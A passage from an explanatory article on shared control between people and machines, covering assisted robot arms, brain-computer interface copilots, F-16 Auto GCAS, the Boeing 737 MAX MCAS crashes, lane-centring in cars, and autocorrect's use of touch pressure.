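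|---|---|---|
| Person has full control | 5% | 0.15 s |
| Fixed α of 0.5 | 15% | 1.15 s |
| Full formula | 27% | 0.20 s |
| Formula without confidence | 16% | 0.28 s |

Most versions of blending taught the robot better than full human control did, so blending seems to matter more than the exact formula. The formula's clearer advantage is that the person regains control almost at once. With a fixed α of 0.5, that takes more than a second.

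On a real arm, after five rounds of corrections, robots trained with blending scooped almonds 50% of the time and put a can in a cupboard 70% of the time, compared with 15% and 40% for robots trained with full human control. These corrections came from experts, including some of the paper's authors. When 14 novices gave corrections, blending saved them time, but the robots learned much less from them. The novices also did not find blending any smoother, although the measured jumps at the start and end of corrections were 57% smaller with blending across the experiments.

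### Keeping a fifth of the control

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that SAPS can still fail when the machine assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by capping α at 0.8. Its assistant also makes its own list of possible goals. A camera on the robot's wrist measures the distance to each visible point, a trained network counts the objects, and a second program groups the points into that number of clusters. The centre of each cluster becomes a possible goal.

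Eighteen people used a real robot arm with this camera system, with direct teleoperation, and with an otherwise identical assistant that was given a list of objects in advance. When the list was complete, the camera system was slightly slower than the assistant with the list and significantly faster than direct teleoperation. In another task, the target stood behind two other objects and was missing from the list. The assistant with the list kept pulling towards the two objects that were on it, and one user complained, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" Average frustration was 5.3 out of 7 with the incomplete list, compared with 2.1 for the camera system and 1.6 for direct teleoperation.

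Belsare and colleagues credit the cap with letting people reach the target at all. But a cap of 0.8 gives limited protection. If the person and the machine command equal speeds in opposite directions, the arm still moves the machine's way at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of that speed. People probably escaped because resisting also lowers the machine's confidence, which is

confidence = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × exp(−distance)

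Pushing fully against the machine instead of with it lowers this by 0.6, which lowers α. An assistant that based its confidence on distance alone would stay at the cap.

Three of the 18 people preferred direct teleoperation in every task, including the one with a complete list. They rated their trust in direct teleoperation at 6.0 out of 7, and in the two assistants at about 4.

### Commands from brain signals

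A brain-computer interface reads commands from brain activity, so a person can use one without moving. *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, a 2024 preprint, notes that implanted electrodes allow good control of a cursor or robot arm but require risky surgery. Non-surgical interfaces perform worse and can be too frustrating to use. Their weak input is a reason to give the machine a large share of the control, but it also means the person can do little to resist when the machine is wrong.

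Lee, Lee and colleagues published that study as *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). They recorded brain activity from the scalp and built two assistants, one for a cursor and one for a robot arm. With the cursor assistant, a participant with paralysis hit targets at 3.9 times the unaided rate. With the arm assistant, the same participant moved randomly chosen blocks to randomly chosen places, a task the participant could not do without it.

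A machine can also detect its own mistakes from the user's brain signals. BCI, Decoded describes an experiment by Weger and colleagues (2026) in which ten people, who had electrodes in their brains to monitor severe epilepsy, played a simple racing game. They changed lanes by making grasping movements, which a brain-computer interface detected from their brain activity. According to *Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface*, which appears to be an earlier version of the paper, when the interface fails to follow the person's intention, a distinctive response begins in the anterior insula and then spreads to the prefrontal cortex.

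A program examined the first second of activity after each lane change and returned the car to its old lane if it detected an error. The researchers set it to avoid false alarms, and it caught about 75% of unwanted lane changes and flagged about 5% of correct ones. By the break-even calculation given earlier, it helps people whose commands are wrong more than about 6% of the time.

Only two of the ten participants played with live corrections. Their combined results improved, but one benefited more than the other. The game made correction easy, because players had three or four seconds to react to an obstacle and a lane change is simple to reverse. The program did not handle commands that the interface missed. All the participants could move their hands, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work for someone with paralysis.

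*Error encoding in human speech motor cortex* (2025) reports error signals in users of an implant that turns attempted speech into text. The system could use these signals to identify its own errors with up to 86% accuracy. Such signals might let a person who cannot push back on a joystick object to what the machine does, though the machine could detect the objection only after acting wrongly.

### How much of the success is the user's?

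A higher success rate with an assistant does not show whether the person or the machine was responsible, so it helps to compare how often each succeeds alone with how often they succeed together. The last two rows come from further tests of SAPS in simulation, one with rearranged household objects and one with chains of five kitchen tasks.

| Task | Machine alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
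| Lunar Lander, slow simulated player | 3% | 15% | 29% |
| Rearranged objects, expert user | 15% | 99% | 93–97% |
| Kitchen tasks, success per task | 91% | 47% | 95% |

In Lunar Lander, the machine cannot know where the flags are, so it depends on the player for nearly every success. With the rearranged objects, the expert succeeded slightly more often alone, and the machine's contribution was speed. Successful trials took 11 to 13 seconds together and 46 by direct teleoperation. In the kitchen, the machine would have completed most tasks anyway, and the person added less than four percentage points. (The 47% for the person alone partly reflects a 12-second limit. With three times as long, it rose to 87%.)

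How long a person spends at the controls is a poor measure of how much they contribute. People gave commands for 11% to 30% of the steps with the rearranged objects and 14% of the steps in the kitchen. These shares are similar, but the commands raised the machine's success rate by about 80 percentage points in one case and 4 in the other. A few well-timed corrections or a single choice of object can decide the outcome.

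Sometimes the person and the assistant contribute such different things that a single percentage for either would mean little. Reddy and colleagues had four people land a real drone on a pad with its camera facing one of four objects. The assistant knew where the pad was but not which object the person had to film. With help, people turned the drone to face the object and then let the assistant fly it to the pad. On their own, they rarely reached the pad, and an assistant alone would have faced the right object only by luck.

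Brain-computer interfaces need a further comparison, in which the assistant receives random signals in place of the person's. An assistant that guides a cursor to one of eight targets would choose the right one an eighth of the time by chance. Only successes above that rate depend on the brain signal. A 3.9-fold improvement is impressive evidence that the combination works, but it does not show how much the person and the assistant each contributed.

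Assistance can also affect how well other machines learn from human demonstrations. Sha and colleagues trained robots to mesh gears by imitating human operators. After learning from unassisted trials, a robot inserted the gear in none of 20 attempts. After learning from the same number of assisted trials, it succeeded in 9. Both sets contained only successful trials, so the difference lay in how people had achieved them. The assisted movements were more regular, probably because a program produced part of each one, and this regularity made them easier for another program to copy.

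### What simulated operators can show

Simulated operators let researchers run thousands of trials, vary one kind of mistake at a time and find bad assistants before anyone uses them. They can also show whether an assistant suits more than one kind of user. In tests by Reddy and colleagues, the pointing player landed successfully 46% of the time with an assistant trained on that player, but never with one trained on the slow player. The slow player, however, did about as well with an assistant trained without any player (29%) as with one trained on the slow player (31%). Some skills, such as keeping the craft level, help almost every user, and a machine can learn them before working with its user.

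A simulated operator usually behaves the same way whether or not it has help, but real people adapt. The drone pilots gave commands at a steady rate when flying alone, but with help they aimed the camera and then stopped giving commands. The students in Dragan and Srinivasa's study steered less precisely with an aggressive assistant. Sha and colleagues list as a limitation that their method assumes people act the same with help as they did in the recordings. They made that assumption less likely to hold by telling participants to concentrate on coarse movements and leave small errors to the assistant.

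Even a modest change in how people behave can make an assistant fail after it has succeeded in simulation. Suppose people inserting a peg miss the hole by 3 millimetres without help, and an assistant learns to correct errors of up to 3 millimetres. In simulation it succeeds every time. If people then aim less carefully because they expect help, and miss by 5 millimetres, an error of 2 millimetres remains, which is too much for a peg with less than a millimetre to spare. People may also adapt in useful ways, such as learning which parts of a task to leave to the machine, and a simulation with fixed behaviour would miss that too.

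A simulated operator also cannot show whether people will want the assistant. It does not lose trust after a wrong movement, and it has no preferences like that of the user with quadriplegia, who wanted to do the work himself even if it took longer. Studying workload, preference and the sense of agency still requires human participants.

Sha and colleagues suggest updating the imitation while people use the assistant. A designer could record another five minutes of people using the assistant, retrain it on the new behaviour, and repeat until their habits stop changing. The test would have to last long enough for those habits to form. Participants in Sha and colleagues' study had five minutes to practise and at most ten trials with help, which is probably too little to show how people would use the assistant after a month.

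## Systems in everyday use: aircraft, cars and keyboards

Fighter jets, airliners, cars and phones have for years used software that alters or replaces commands, so they can provide evidence of how people treat an assistant they use routinely. But nobody assigned these systems to users at random, and dramatic events are better documented than ordinary ones. Investigators spent a year reconstructing one eleven-minute flight that ended in a crash, while a correct override that prevents a typing error usually leaves no record.

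### A takeover at the last second

Pilots of F-16 fighter jets fly fast and low, and sometimes turn so hard that they lose consciousness. Three-quarters of F-16 fatalities come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, so since 2014 many F-16s have carried software called Auto GCAS that can take over the controls.

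Auto GCAS software compares the aircraft's GPS position and course with the surrounding terrain. According to Aviation Today (2018), it takes control once it is too late for the pilot to react, steers clear of the ground and then returns control. Suplisson (2015), in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, calls the system aggressive because its manoeuvres are extremely agile. Measured by the machine's share of control, α, it is timid for nearly the whole flight, with α at 0, and then α jumps to 1 for a few seconds.

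Designers of ground collision avoidance systems (GCAS) work to three requirements, in order of priority. First, the system must do no harm, so its manoeuvre must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or send it out of control, and the pilot must be able to intervene. Second, it must not interfere with normal flying. Third, it must keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. *GCAS introduction*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) VAIL Project, explains this order by noting that pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting them.

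Under the break-even rule alone, the system would act much earlier. If saving one life matters as much as avoiding 10,000 needless pull-ups, a takeover is justified whenever the chance of a crash exceeds 1 in 10,001. But the rule treats each override separately, and a pilot tired of false alarms can switch the system off for every later flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. If an earlier trigger raised that to 99% but led one pilot in ten to switch the system off, it would prevent only about 89% (0.9 × 0.99).

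Auto GCAS does not estimate what the pilot is trying to do. A pilot diving at a target and a pilot who has passed out may follow the same path for a while, but the system waits long enough that a conscious pilot who has seen the ground pulls up before it acts. Almost any pilot still heading for the ground at that point would want it to intervene. This depends on accurate terrain data and an accurate position. Defence Blog mentions an override function, which the pilot can use if either is wrong.

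The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system. In one case described by Edwards AFB, the air base where the Air Force tested the system, a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn and the aircraft pulled itself up. The judgement is easy there, but it is harder when the pilot was awake and might have recovered a moment later. The count also leaves out the needless activations that pilots put up with, so it measures only the system's benefit.

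*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with Air Force F-16 pilots, who generally trusted the system. Its reliable performance, including its saves, had strengthened that trust, though pilots kept some scepticism. The interviews also raised the possibility that a display symbol showing an approaching takeover could change how pilots fly. If pilots used the symbol to judge how low they could safely go, a system designed as a last resort would become part of ordinary flying.

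### A takeover that kept coming back

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall and in tight manoeuvres, these engines make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow (FAA, 2020). Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brings the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

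Pilots raise or lower the nose in two ways. Pulling or pushing the column moves the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the stabiliser. Thumb switches on the column tilt the whole stabiliser, which pilots call trimming. The stabiliser is more powerful than the elevator, so if it tilts far enough to force the nose down, even pulling the column all the way back won't raise it.

MCAS operated in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. An aircraft stalls if this angle gets too large. The 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. It had no measure of confidence, so in effect it treated that sensor's readings as certain.

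A pilot could stop MCAS by pressing the thumb switches, but releasing them reset it. If the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command tilted the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so the commands could add up. Two other switches in the cockpit cut electric power to the stabiliser and ended the cycle for good, but Boeing had not told airlines or pilots that MCAS existed.

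### Eleven minutes on Lion Air Flight 610

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a replacement sensor on its left side that read 21 degrees too high. The flight recorder shows that the captain's control column began to shake as the nose lifted off the runway, warning of a stall that was not happening. The two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes.

About two minutes into the flight, the crew retracted the flaps, and automatic trim pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again. This disabled MCAS, though apparently neither pilot knew it would. Nearly three minutes later, the flaps were fully retracted again. The pilots do not discuss this change on the cockpit recording.

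Over the next five minutes MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times, about once every 15 seconds, and the captain trimmed it back up each time. The nose-up inputs added up to roughly two minutes of trim, compared with a little over a minute and a half of nose-down trim from MCAS. The aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet. Meanwhile the first officer talked to air traffic control and read through a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which did not cover the problem.

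The captain then asked the first officer to take over the flying. The stabiliser setting at that point was 5.4 units, and lower numbers mean more nose-down.

| Local time | Automatic nose-down trim | Setting afterwards | First officer's nose-up trim before the next activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 s | 3.4 | 1 s |
| 06:31:15 | 3 s | 2.9 | 5 s |
| 06:31:27 | 8 s | 1.3 | 2 s |
| 06:31:43 | 4 s | 0.3 | 2 s |

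In these four rounds the first officer applied 10 seconds of trim against 23 seconds from MCAS. He was also pulling on the control column, with a force of 93 pounds by the end. He may not have realised how much the captain had been trimming. MCAS activated once more at 06:31:53, and the recording stopped a second later. All 189 people on board died.

Dragan and Srinivasa had proposed that a machine should take an operator's resistance as a sign that its prediction is wrong. The crew of Flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times, and each time it activated again after their input ended. MCAS added its commands to the pilots' with no limit on the total, whereas an averaging rule would at least have weighed the two against each other.

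The same aircraft had the same fault the night before, and that crew landed safely after using the cut-out switches. According to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), an off-duty first officer was also in the cockpit, and having another person watching seems to have been crucial. After landing, the crew reported some of the malfunctions but left out the shaking column and the use of the switches. The log therefore understated the failure, and the aircraft flew again in the morning.

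Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that this assumption was incorrect when the system activated repeatedly. The crew often responded promptly with the thumb switches, but while dealing with several alarms they did not recognise a pattern that called for the cut-out switches. By contrast, laboratory subjects who cancel a wrong movement in a second have usually just been told what the machine does.

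The investigators attributed the crash to more than software. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) summarises the nine contributing factors they listed, which included the reliance on a single sensor. Less than five months later, a false reading from the left sensor set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes how the crew found it increasingly hard, and finally impossible, to hold the nose up before the aircraft crashed, killing another 157 people.

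The two MCAS accidents are strong evidence of how control was lost. The flight recorders show each command and its effect, so investigators can trace what happened without a comparison group, and the same fault started the same sequence both times. However, two accidents cannot give a failure rate, and there is no public count of the flights on which MCAS behaved as intended.

### Limiting what MCAS can do

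The FAA grounded the aircraft in March 2019 and let it return to service in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software.

| | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | One sensor | Two sensors, compared; MCAS rejects readings that differ by more than 5.5° |
| After the pilot trims against it | Activates again five seconds after the switch is released | Stays off until the angle of attack has returned to low |
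| Total movement | A fixed amount per activation, with no overall limit | Stops while the column alone can still control the nose |

The first change, comparing the two sensors, is a crude measure of confidence in their readings. The sensors on Flight 610 differed by 21 degrees, so the revised MCAS would not have activated. The other changes matter because the comparison cannot detect two sensors that fail in the same way.

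The third change limits the software's total authority across an event, which is stricter than capping α. Suppose the column can offset 3 units of stabiliser movement and each activation adds 2. The pilot is still in control after one activation, but a second, if unopposed, brings the total to 4, which is more than the column can offset. A cap on each activation would only delay that point, whereas a cap on the total lets the pilot overcome the software by pulling the column, however often it activates. Belsare and colleagues' cap on the machine's share is weaker than a cap on the total because it only slows an arm that is moving the wrong way.

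Boeing also repaired an alert that warns pilots when the two sensors disagree, which was supposed to be standard but had worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge. The remaining changes are new procedures and training, but the FAA required that safe flight after a foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. This reverses the earlier assumption that the pilot was the safeguard against the software.

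Auto GCAS has far more power than MCAS had, since it takes over the aircraft completely. It is easier to accept because it acts briefly, when nearly every pilot would agree with it. MCAS worked against the pilots' explicit commands for minutes, based on a reading from one sensor that the other sensor contradicted.

### Steering together with the car

Many new cars have lane-centring, which keeps steering towards the middle of the lane while the driver remains responsible for the car. Drivers often have good reasons to be elsewhere in the lane, for example when passing a truck that has drifted close to the line. Manufacturers have handled such conflicts between driver and system differently.

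On the Ford and Nissan systems that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has tested, lane-centring stays on while the driver steers within the lane, letting the driver decide the car's position. The IIHS calls this cooperative steering. On the Tesla and General Motors systems, steering switches lane-centring off. A Tesla driver then has to reactivate it, according to the IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). The General Motors system can resume by itself, but only after the driver has returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering, and sometimes after a lag.

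None of these systems estimates what the driver intends. Turning the wheel is enough to win the disagreement, and the designs differ only in what happens next. Under cooperative steering, a correction takes nothing but the movement itself. Where steering switches the system off, the driver also has to get it going again, so a small correction becomes a small chore. (The pedals work alike in all four. Pressing the accelerator overrides the system until the driver lets go, and braking switches it off.)

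Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used one of the four systems. The owners watched videos of a car like theirs on an empty stretch of highway, then passing a pickup and trailer that drove close to the lane line, then passing the same pickup after it had been weaving. They reported what they would do with their hands and the steering wheel in each situation.

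After allowing for how people said they would drive without assistance, owners of cooperative systems were 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side on the empty road, 26% more likely beside the steady pickup and 29% more likely beside the weaving one. They were also 40% less likely to say they would keep both hands off the wheel beside the steady pickup and 48% less likely beside the weaving one, but on the empty road there was practically no difference.

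The second pair of percentages makes the difference look larger than it is. With the weaving pickup, 9% of Tesla owners and 11% of General Motors owners would have kept their hands off the wheel, compared with 7% of Ford owners and 3% of Nissan owners, or about one driver in ten compared with one in twenty. The difference in steering involves more people, since a third of Tesla and General Motors owners would have moved over, compared with more than 40% of Ford and Nissan owners.

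Most owners of all four makes believed that their system stayed on while they steered, including most of those whose systems switch off. If the design changes behaviour, it must therefore do so mainly through habit. Mueller suggests that people become reluctant to intervene when they have to keep reactivating the system afterwards. This would be a learned response to the extra effort, not a deliberate choice.

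But the owners had chosen their cars, and drivers who would rather let the car handle everything than steer may prefer a Tesla to a Ford. Mueller and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for how often people drove hands-free and what they would do without assistance, but they could not adjust for every difference between the brands' customers. The answers also describe what drivers intended to do in a situation shown on video. On the road, a driver who means to take the wheel may be looking at a phone when the truck swerves.

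Between 13% and 18% of each group of these owners preferred to be involved in the steering, while two-thirds or more preferred to let the system handle things. In the laboratory, people's sense of agency weakened when the machine had a large share of control, but this does not seem to trouble most people who bought a car that steers itself. Their preference is awkward for designers, because the driver still has to catch the system's mistakes. There is also little evidence so far that lane-centring prevents crashes. In a study of BMW and Nissan vehicles, IIHS researchers found no benefit from partial automation beyond that of features such as automatic emergency braking.

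Some systems that stay on when overruled resist the driver's hands so strongly that owners complain that the car fights them. Some manufacturers make the resistance start high and fade quickly as the driver keeps turning, so a bump of the wheel has little effect but a deliberate turn soon overrides the system. According to Mueller and colleagues, nobody yet knows how much resistance is best.

### Which interventions drivers leave on

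Lane-departure prevention intervenes less often than lane-centring. It acts only when the car starts to leave its lane, nudging the steering or braking lightly on one side. It relies only on the turn signal to infer whether the driver means to leave, and does not intervene if the signal is on. Many drivers change lanes without signalling, and the system treats these changes as mistakes.

Drivers can turn lane departure prevention off, so their cars' settings show whether they tolerate it. For *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) had observers check 2,384 vehicles brought in for servicing at dealerships around Washington, DC. They included only systems that keep the last setting when the engine restarts. Of the vehicles that could steer themselves back into their lane, 76% had that function on, 11% had only the warning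 on, and 13% had both off.

Drivers seem to object more to noise than to being steered. In the same vehicles, 14% of audible speed warnings were on, compared with 70% of visual ones. Lane systems that beep were off more often than those that vibrate the wheel. An earlier survey, reported in IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, also found that systems that steer were more likely to be on than systems that only warn. Everyone in the car hears a beep, and the driver still has to make the correction that a system steering correctly would have made.

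The 76% average depends heavily on which cars were in the sample. Mazda and Volvo each made up about a third of it, because the researchers spent longer at those dealerships. The share of cars with steering intervention on ranged from 35% for Ford to 97% for Mazda. Customers' tastes probably do not differ that much between dealerships, so the design and factory settings must account for a good part of the range.

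Cox and colleagues found that lane systems controlled through a settings menu were 15% more likely to be on than those controlled by a button, after allowing for manufacturer and other differences. This suggests that some drivers leave the feature on because turning it off is a nuisance. Similarly, most people in Collier and colleagues' study left the dial at its starting position. A high rate of use therefore shows that people tolerate an intervention, but not that they want it.

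Use of lane functions has risen. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that 87% of vehicles had some lane function on, up from 51% in a similar study published about seven years earlier. Over that period manufacturers moved controls into menus, replaced beeps with vibration, and switched from warnings to steering. These changes happened together, and the mix of brands also changed, so the figures cannot show how much each contributed.

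### What regulators require

The European Union regulates the driver's authority over some safety systems rather than leaving it to manufacturers. Its General Safety Regulation requires new cars to have automatic emergency braking and emergency lane-keeping, and the driver must be able to override both. Drivers can switch the two systems off only one at a time, through a sequence of actions, and both come back on the next time the car starts. The regulation therefore gives drivers more freedom to override a single intervention than to keep the system off.

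UN Regulation 79, which the EU and many other countries apply, limits the force a driver needs to override a lane-keeping system's steering to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. UN Regulation 171, adopted in 2024 for systems that steer continuously under the driver's supervision, also gives the driver's steering priority. The 93 pounds of force that the first officer of Flight 610 was pulling equal more than 400 newtons. Aircraft columns are designed to take more force to move than steering wheels, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a limit in newtons is useful because an inspector can test it. Mueller and colleagues describe partial automation in the United States as unregulated.

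### Autocorrect and the firm press

The most familiar override of all is on a phone. Keys on a touchscreen are smaller than fingertips, so a phone keyboard treats each touch as evidence about the intended letter. When the user presses the space bar, it compares possible words:

P(word | touches) ∝ P(touches | word) × P(word)

The first factor on the right is how likely these touches would be if the user meant that word. The second is how common the word is, usually given the words before it. This is the same use of Bayes' rule as in predicting a reach, with words in place of objects and touches in place of the path.

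Suppose someone types "fir", and the middle touch lands between two neighbouring keys, 2 millimetres from the centre of the I and 4 from the centre of the O. The other letters are clear. If touches scatter around their target in a bell curve with standard deviation s, then

P(touch | key) ∝ exp(−distance² / 2s²)

With s = 2 millimetres, the touch is 4.5 times as likely if the person meant I as if they meant O. But if "for" is 100 times as common as "fir" in that sentence, the keyboard gives "for" a probability of 100/104.5, or 0.96, and replaces the word. Most people who produce these touches did mean "for", but the replacement is wrong for a forester who meant "fir".

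The user here has no way to say "I meant that" before the keyboard acts. Weir, Pohl and colleagues (2014), in *Uncertain Text Entry on Mobile Devices*, provided one. On their keyboard, pressing harder tells the program that the touch is accurate, which narrows the bell curve, so the letters count for more and the language model for less. In the example, a firm press might halve s:

| Press | s | Odds from the touch, "fir" to "for" | Probability of "for" | Probability of "fir" |
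|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 mm | 4.5 to 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Firm | 1 mm | 403 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

When the user presses firmly, the keyboard keeps "fir", although the finger landed in the same place and the word is just as rare. Even with a firm press, the keyboard would have written "for" if the touch had landed nearer the O.

In the experiments, control over certainty helped people type faster and left them less text to correct by hand. The same paper tests a second method, which learns how a person's touches typically miss, with no effort from the user. This method cut character errors by up to 7% compared with a baseline, but by at most 1.3% compared with a leading commercial keyboard. Commercial keyboards had presumably already gained most of what modelling touches can offer.

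Pressure solves the recurring problem in assistive teleoperation of how much weight to give each command. Song and colleagues' system gives less weight to commands from a noisy device, but the designer fixes that weight in advance. A person usually knows which commands they are sure of, and can show it by pressing firmly as they give them, without answering a separate question. Similarly, pushing harder on the controls of Smith and colleagues' robot lowers the machine's share of control. Pressure would work less well for people with tremor or weak hands, who may be unable to press firmly when they are sure. It also requires a screen that measures force. Apple had sold phones with such screens since 2015 but dropped the feature in 2019.

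Ordinary autocorrect instead relies on the user to undo its mistakes. Deleting the replacement or tapping the original word takes a second or two, so a wrong correction does little damage if the user notices it, but more if the message is sent with the wrong word. Many keyboards leave the word alone after one reversal, whereas MCAS did not use the pilots' reversals as evidence that it might be wrong.

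Users' memories are a poor guide to how often autocorrect is wrong. Suppose a keyboard makes 95 right corrections and 5 wrong ones, and its user notices all the wrong ones but only a tenth of the right ones. The user will remember about 15 corrections, 5 of them wrong, and conclude that autocorrect is wrong a third of the time. A manufacturer could get a better estimate by logging corrections and reversals, although unnoticed errors would still be counted as successes. It could also randomly assign users different correction thresholds and compare how much they retype, which is easy to do on phones but would be unacceptable in a vehicle carrying passengers.
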